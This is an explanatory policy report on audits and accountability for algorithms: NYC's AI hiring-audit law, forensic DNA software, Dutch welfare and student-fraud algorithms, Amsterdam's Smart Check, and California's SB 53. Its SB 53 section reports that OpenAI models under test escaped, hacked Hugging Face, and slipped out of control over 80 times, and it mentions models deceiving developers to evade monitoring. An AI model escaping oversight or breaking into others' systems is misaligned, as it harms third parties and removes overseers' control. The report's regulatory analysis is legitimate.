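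In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them that an employer is using it.

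The Comptroller also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits, which had used lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the review would not have caught an employer that used a tool and published nothing. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

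Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, which would make it dependent on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively but rarely tried. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the law does not require a complaint before enforcement, and DCWP had reviewed the 32 companies using researchers' lists.

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to look into why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 possible violations. Timko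 and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, still expect enforcement to become more structured, and the law firm DLA Piper expects it to become tougher. DCI sells these audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both have something to gain if employers take the law more seriously.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more combative under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a campaign against hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine had set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement, but the city does not appear to have announced any fine or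 settlement under it in 2026, so the Comptroller's review has so far produced only promises.

A change in state law may matter more. On 19 December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise claims based on disparate impact, so a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. Hall's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts this with President Trump's order that federal agencies give such claims low priority. The city's audits measure disparate impact, so a rejected applicant could try to use a published ratio as evidence in court. That would give the audits some of the force that Local Law 144 lacks, but it would also give employers another reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them.

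### Effects on hiring, and the case for the law

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or merely making it harder to monitor. A proper test would compare hiring before and after the law, or employers that had audits with similar ones that did not, but neither comparison is possible from the public documents. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare the audits of 2023 with those of 2024, but found follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 from the first year. Some of the follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

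The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires officials to study how automated tools affect workers, including in hiring, though the study will cover only city employees. The report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

Some of the law's benefits could be hard to observe. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and developers have strong incentives to keep impact ratios above 0.8, so the law may have deterred bias by leading a vendor to adjust a tool before its first audit, or an employer to abandon one that was likely to do badly. But an employer can also avoid the audit altogether by giving the software's score slightly less weight on paper, which is cheaper than fixing the software and doesn't help applicants.

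Defenders can point out that the law created a market for auditors of hiring software, of whom Gerchick and colleagues counted 11. It also made information about some tools public for the first time, and the 116 audits wouldn't exist without it. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the New York City Public Advocate, the elected official who acts as the city's watchdog, calls the law "first-in-the-nation" and presents it as an example of cities and states acting without comprehensive national legislation. Wright and colleagues, despite their findings, call it "promising and landmark". These are good reasons to keep and improve the law, but they aren't evidence that any employer has stopped using a biased tool because of an audit.

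Several improvements seem fairly easy. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. They also want each audit to identify the version of the tool and the period its data covers. Such a register would make it harder to change or delete a bad result, but it would not reveal an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it. To reach those employers, the city would have to widen the definition of the tools the law covers, or require employers to declare all their hiring software and explain why any of it is exempt.

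### Audits of forensic DNA software

Research on forensic DNA software suggests that a more detailed standard would not necessarily solve the problem. When a crime-scene sample contains several people's DNA, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly the sample points to a suspect. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, which is a second-party audit because the laboratory is the software maker's customer.

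In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. The tests are supposed to establish the limits within which a laboratory can rely on the software, such as how many people's DNA a sample may contain. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with the five audit reports in a public repository. All five concerned STRmix, which its makers say laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases. Read generously, all five reports met the standard, but none set limits on the software's use.

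The standard's wording helps explain how this could happen. It tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. For example, an analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can badly distort the result. In one report from New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of these the software's result wrongly favored excluding a true contributor. The report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct the odd results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. The laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland avoided this problem by giving the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case.

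The study covers only five audits, and three were finished before the standard existed. Only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. The study is therefore better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories have responded to it. Jin and colleagues also chose the most lenient reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, and an official assessor might be stricter. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. They have professional reasons to look for faults, but they have also read dozens of such audits, which few judges have.

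Limits on use matter because courts enforce them. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established in their own tests. Yet a court may treat compliance with a standard as a sign of quality. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

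## Dutch algorithms for detecting benefit and student-grant fraud

In the Netherlands, two national agencies used fraud-detection systems for years before anyone properly examined them for bias. Amsterdam tested a similar system and abandoned it after a bad result. New York's Local Law 144 does not require employers to abandon a system that tests badly. The three Dutch cases allow a fairly direct comparison between reviewing a system after it has done harm and testing it beforehand.

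### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 they adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from experience and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The official who handled a high-scoring application could not see what had produced the score. The authorities then suspended the family's benefit and asked for more evidence, often without saying what was missing. Fraud detection also had to pay for itself out of the money it recovered, which gave the authorities a reason to reclaim as much as they could. Some parents had to repay large sums at once because of a missing signature.

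Parents, whistleblowers, lawyers, journalists, politicians and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm, and the scandal became public in 2018. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, states that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. It had awarded these victims an average of about €40,400, or roughly €1.8 billion in total. These figures cover the whole scandal, and harsh rules would have hurt many of these families even without the model.

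The national data protection authority, which enforces privacy law, acted late. In July 2020, it ruled that the tax office's use of second nationalities was unlawful and discriminatory (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The office should have deleted those records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in early 2021 that the regulator had lacked the staff to finish its investigation in time to impose a fine. The regulator nevertheless fined the tax office €2.75 million later that year. In April 2022, it fined the office another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). A tax office pays fines with public money, so they probably deter it less than they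 would a company.

### How DUO chose which students to check

DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. After a newspaper reported in 2009 that some students were lying about where they lived, the education ministry, DUO and several municipalities held a workshop to come up with warning signs. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes how the designers used experience and "common sense" to turn these ideas into a risk profile. Investigators later found no analysis showing that the chosen factors were related to fraud.

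From 2012 an algorithm gave every student with the higher grant a risk score between 0 and 180. It used fixed rules and did not learn from data. Students scored higher if they were young, lived close to their parents or attended vocational college. The weight for education ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those at the lowest vocational levels. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate, mainly from the higher-risk groups, using further criteria such as whether the student lived with a relative. Contractors made about 24,000 unannounced home visits between 2012 and 2022, and sometimes questioned the neighbours if nobody was home. DUO only had to show that a student plausibly lived somewhere else before it could reclaim the extra money and impose a fine.

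DUO's failure was to keep its system running for about five years after the childcare scandal became public. The system's designers could not have learned from that scandal, because the system was a year older than the tax authorities' model. In 2017, questions about the childcare case led education officials to consider whether DUO's profile might discriminate. They decided that it could not, because it did not include race. A request from parliament in 2021 produced much the same answer.

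DUO also had more specific warnings. It knew in 2010 that its staff were mainly selecting vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. In 2020 DUO sent one student an email that accidentally showed the addresses of 28 others, and the student noticed that nearly all had non-Dutch surnames. The student's lawyer raised this with DUO and then in court, but DUO replied that its criteria were objective, and the court did not examine the profile. DutchNews.nl's *Ethnic minority students more often accused of financial fraud* (2023) reports that in June 2023 a spokesman still said the childcare scandal gave DUO no reason to re-evaluate its methods.

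### What the audits of DUO measured

That month a group of Dutch news organisations, including the investigative platform Investico, published the results of a survey of 32 lawyers about students who had challenged DUO's decisions. Of the 376 students, 367 had a migration background. This did not prove that DUO's selection was biased, because people who hire lawyers are not a representative sample. But in response the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the profiling, switched DUO to random checks and commissioned outside research. The consultancy PwC confirmed the indirect discrimination in March 2024, and the government apologised.

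DUO did not record students' ethnicity, which made the bias difficult to measure. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, therefore counted how many students in each category of education, age and distance had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms, used these counts to complete its study in May 2024. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the algorithm labelled students with a non-European background "high risk" twice as often as students of Dutch descent. In the manual selection that followed, staff chose students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students the algorithm had labelled low-risk, staff chose those with a migration background 1.8 times as often.

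The human stage therefore seems to have made the disparity considerably worse. Statistics Netherlands warned that this did not prove prejudice, because DUO's instructions to staff, such as not to visit student residences, could have the same effect. The figures measured whom DUO selected, not how many of those students it had wrongly accused.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to find the same bias without any data on ethnicity. Their software sorts people into groups that the algorithm treats differently, then checks on a separate part of the data that the differences are not due to chance. In data on 214,599 students from 2014, it found a group of 35,042 in which the algorithm had labelled 50% of students high-risk, compared with 3% in the lowest-risk group. The researchers used the national statistics to estimate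 that 41% of the first group and 10% of the second had a non-European background.

DUO could have run a test like this on its own records. But the group the software found was mostly vocational students living near their parents. DUO already knew it was giving those students higher scores, so someone still had to ask who they were. Several of the researchers also worked for Algorithm Audit, so the study is not a fully independent check on the foundation's earlier results.

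### Compensation for students

In October 2024 a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led to the check. The next month the government promised to reverse all the decisions that depended on the profile. It set aside €61 million, of which €47 million was for the students and €14 million for administration, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*.

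In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the harm and announced a further €80 million, half of it for administration. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that about 10,000 students whom DUO fined or ordered to repay money can receive €2,000 each, and another 12,000 who had a home visit without financial consequences can receive €500 each. Students can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may last until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful.

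This is a substantial remedy, but a student whom DUO fined in 2012 waited at least twelve years for it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditing a system only after deployment can delay remedies and let harm spread. Ghizlan, a former vocational student, told Amnesty International that the minister's apology "won't give me my years back".

### The Court of Audit's review of nine algorithms

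The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, had reviewed government algorithms more widely while DUO's profile was still in use. In 2021 it developed basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. It then chose nine algorithms agencies were using, favouring those with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse. Among other things, the auditors asked whether each agency had decided who was responsible for the algorithm, checked it for bias, assessed its effects on privacy and controlled access to the system.

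According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the three algorithms that passed matched traffic fines to number plates, checked benefit payments and decided whether people were medically fit to drive. The police had not checked for bias in software that predicted where crime would occur. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly. *Gender Shades* exposed this kind of weakness in commercial products. The algorithms for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic business support had weak security controls.

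The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the agencies on these faults. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The Court could recommend changes but left ministers to make them. Its next study, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), surveyed 70 organisations and did not retest the nine algorithms. The organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of them.

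DUO was not among the nine agencies. Applying the Court's requirements to DUO's algorithm would probably have exposed the lack of any check for bias, but a review of only nine algorithms was likely to leave it out.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, city staff read each new application for welfare and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. From 2021 the city developed a model called Smart Check to do this initial screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its staff. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a joint account of the project.

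Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Its developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. They knew that apparently neutral facts could still stand in for ethnicity, as had happened at DUO, so they compared the model's mistakes across groups, which required choosing a definition of fairness. The table converts Lighthouse's percentages for the first version of the model into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

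| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not warrant investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Flagged by the model | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| As a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| As a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Two of these percentages suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden it should spread evenly.

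The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reviewed the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the city's staff were.

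The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which came from past investigations. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the association in the data between a non-Western background and a problem, and after retraining, the difference in wrong flags almost disappeared. But the gap in the table's last row widened, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

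On these results the model looked fairer than the staff, so in the summer of 2023 the city used it on all new applications for about three months. This time the flags led to real investigations. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of its original bias. It also led to more investigations, but each was barely more likely to find a problem. The threshold for a flag was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation while staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving Smart Check.

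### Why the test could stop the model

Amsterdam had said in advance what Smart Check should achieve, so it could recognise a failure. The department running the test could also act on the result without waiting for a court or regulator. Dropping the model was easy because staff could go back to reading the applications themselves and had no years of past decisions to reverse. Stopping an established system is harder. The Court of Audit noted that when the Social Insurance Bank switched off one of its algorithms, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

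The live pilot was essential because the earlier test on past applications had made the retrained model look safe, and a city that stopped there would have adopted it. However, real applicants suffered the consequences of the pilot's mistakes, so it only partly counts as a test before use.

Outside scrutiny may have helped too. Lighthouse had asked for the model's code and documents in January 2023, before the pilot began, so officials knew that journalists would be able to check their work. But the model had failed on efficiency as well as fairness, which gave the city a reason to drop it even without outside scrutiny. It is less clear what Amsterdam would have done with a biased model that saved money. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had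 never audited its model for bias.

A serious objection to the city's decision is that it did not hold its staff to the same standard. When the city measured the older process, it found bias there too. Staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The model erred in the same directions during the pilot, so the city may have replaced a biased model with an equally biased process. Nobody can tell which was worse that summer, because the model had fully replaced the staff's first reading, leaving nothing to compare it with. The DUO figures also give reason not to assume that people are fairer than software.

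Even so, the objection does not show that Amsterdam should have kept Smart Check, because a model that causes more investigations without finding problems more reliably is a poor replacement for staff, even if it is no more biased than they are. The objection does suggest that the city should have kept measuring the staff's mistakes after the pilot. The pilot would also have been much more informative if the city had randomly split the applications between the two methods.

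### The algorithm register and the data regulator by 2026

In 2021, Amnesty International called for a public register of government algorithms, and the Netherlands now has one. In 2024, however, the Court of Audit found that the register listed only 5% of the AI systems in the Court's survey. Many of the missing systems were experiments, but the Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

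Listing an algorithm in a public register does not guarantee that the information is useful. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than the staff, and omits the results of the pilot. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned the model for failing on fairness and accuracy.

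A register might not have exposed DUO either. The government told parliament in 2011 that DUO would use a risk profile, and reported how many cheats the pilots had found. Nobody published, or even calculated, how the profile affected different groups. A register would need to include these effects to help an outsider find the next such case.

The data regulator has become more outspoken. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the regulator's warning that agencies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated. But it began investigating DUO only after the press reports of June 2023. In November 2024 it ruled that DUO had processed students' data unlawfully because it had no objective justification for its three criteria. Amnesty International points out that the ruling covered only the algorithm and not the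 manual selection, where the disparity was greatest.

Faulty systems were still coming to light in February 2026, when DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* reported criticism of the tools the service used to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend. The EU's AI Act will eventually require public bodies to assess how high-risk AI affects people's rights before they use it to decide on benefits. But the Act may not apply to a system like DUO's, because it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The education ministry said in 2024 that it planned to bring back risk-based checks on students, but had not decided whether to use an algorithm.

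## California's disclosure law for frontier AI developers

Amsterdam set its own targets for Smart Check and dropped the model when it missed them. California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), takes a similar approach by requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

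A law like this can make developers disclose more without changing how any of them build or release models. So far there is some evidence that developers are disclosing more, but almost none that their models have changed.

### What developers have to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

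A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it will apply, how it uses outside evaluators and protects model weights from theft. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

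The law is much less specific about what a developer should promise in its framework. It sets no level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back, just as New York's Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for hiring tools. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside evaluation, but could apparently satisfy the law by writing that it rarely uses any.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, which most of them already published. The Legislature acknowledged in the law that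 the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 therefore made an existing practice mandatory, and only part of what developers now publish is likely to be new.

Some of the new information never reaches the public. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the public records law. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

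The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. The penalty covers failing to follow the framework as well as failing to publish it, and false or misleading statements unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only large developers face the penalty. Smaller ones also have duties under SB 53, but it sets no penalty for ignoring them. The law does not give the attorney general the power to stop a release.

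### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring qualifies only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

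In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an incident like the one in July, but the definition deserves some suspicion because it is narrow and was written by a company it would regulate.

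Under the law, whistleblowers are the main source of information that a company has not reported. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who, with reasonable cause, reports a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

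These protections are fairly strong, but they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An ordinary engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. The new protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists, who did much to expose the Dutch scandals.

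### Anthropic's promise to pause

SB 53 binds a developer to the promises in its framework only until the developer changes them. The developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but neither needs anyone's approval.

A developer can easily withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The third version no longer committed the company to pausing regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

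Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a policy that separated measures it would take by itself from measures it thought the whole industry should take. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of its safety work. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone once competitors were pressing ahead, which is the only situation in which such a promise matters. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it was taking credit for the promise.

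SB 53 could hardly have prevented the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements, and it treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the new version and give its reasons, which it did anyway. Anthropic now publishes more about its risks, but it has given up the commitment most likely to stop it from building a dangerous model.

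Legal liability could make this worse. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises, or to put the ambitious ones in a document the law does not cover. But a company that has to announce and defend each retreat may avoid some retreats out of embarrassment, and the public would not hear about those.

### The first complaints against OpenAI

OpenAI also keeps two documents, which has led to a dispute over whether it broke the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds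 of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a tier from one to three for each, with particular safeguards depending on the tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy does not cover loss of control, the risk that the July hack had just drawn attention to.

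The allegation looks fairly strong on the published facts. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it does under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. A court might still accept that the older tests were equivalent for some of the categories. If the court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

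Whatever a court decides about the complaint, SB 53 helped by requiring OpenAI to make a specific public promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, could then compare the company's releases with that promise. The comparison does not seem to have delayed or altered any of the three models.

The state has acted against OpenAI mainly over the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and obstructing the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information,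 blog posts and redacted messages.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because a violation of another law can count as unfair competition in California. But the older laws let the state seek an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a fine.

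The investigation also produced information that the disclosure law had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 itself.

### The argument for gathering evidence first

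Supporters of SB 53 would consider it unfair to judge the law by whether it has already changed a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe SB 53's provisions as "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also presents disclosure as a source of information that later policy will need.

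The fullest version of this argument is in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in November 2026. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks what they claim.

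The study offers more guidance on carrying out the law than assessment of its first year. It describes several basic questions as unresolved, including how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve. One of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. The contributors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it.

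Critics doubt that the law delivers the "verify" half of the slogan. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom's own opinion that the bill "does a little, not enough". It points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction was accurate. A nonprofit found the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's public documents, and the attorney general began the formal investigation after a hack that OpenAI itself had announced.

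It is reasonable to want evidence before writing detailed rules, and a law in force for less than a year has had little time to provide it. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. But SB 53 failed to collect the most important evidence of its first year, because its definition of an incident did not cover an AI system breaking into another company. The best defense of the law is that California can now correct the definition, and that a company that opposed the law is asking it to. If the Legislature does so, the law will have worked somewhat as its supporters hoped, though an accident will have contributed a good deal to that result.

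### Outside audits in Illinois and New York

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety rules, and the attorney general could have demanded the full report. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the next bill also dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible and a threat to open-source development. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local after the July hack that Newsom should have signed the first one. An auditor might have noticed OpenAI's weak test environment, depending on what the auditor examined and when.

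New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls compulsory transparency the right place to start while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and raises the maximum penalty for a repeated violation to $3 million, but it does not require an outside audit.

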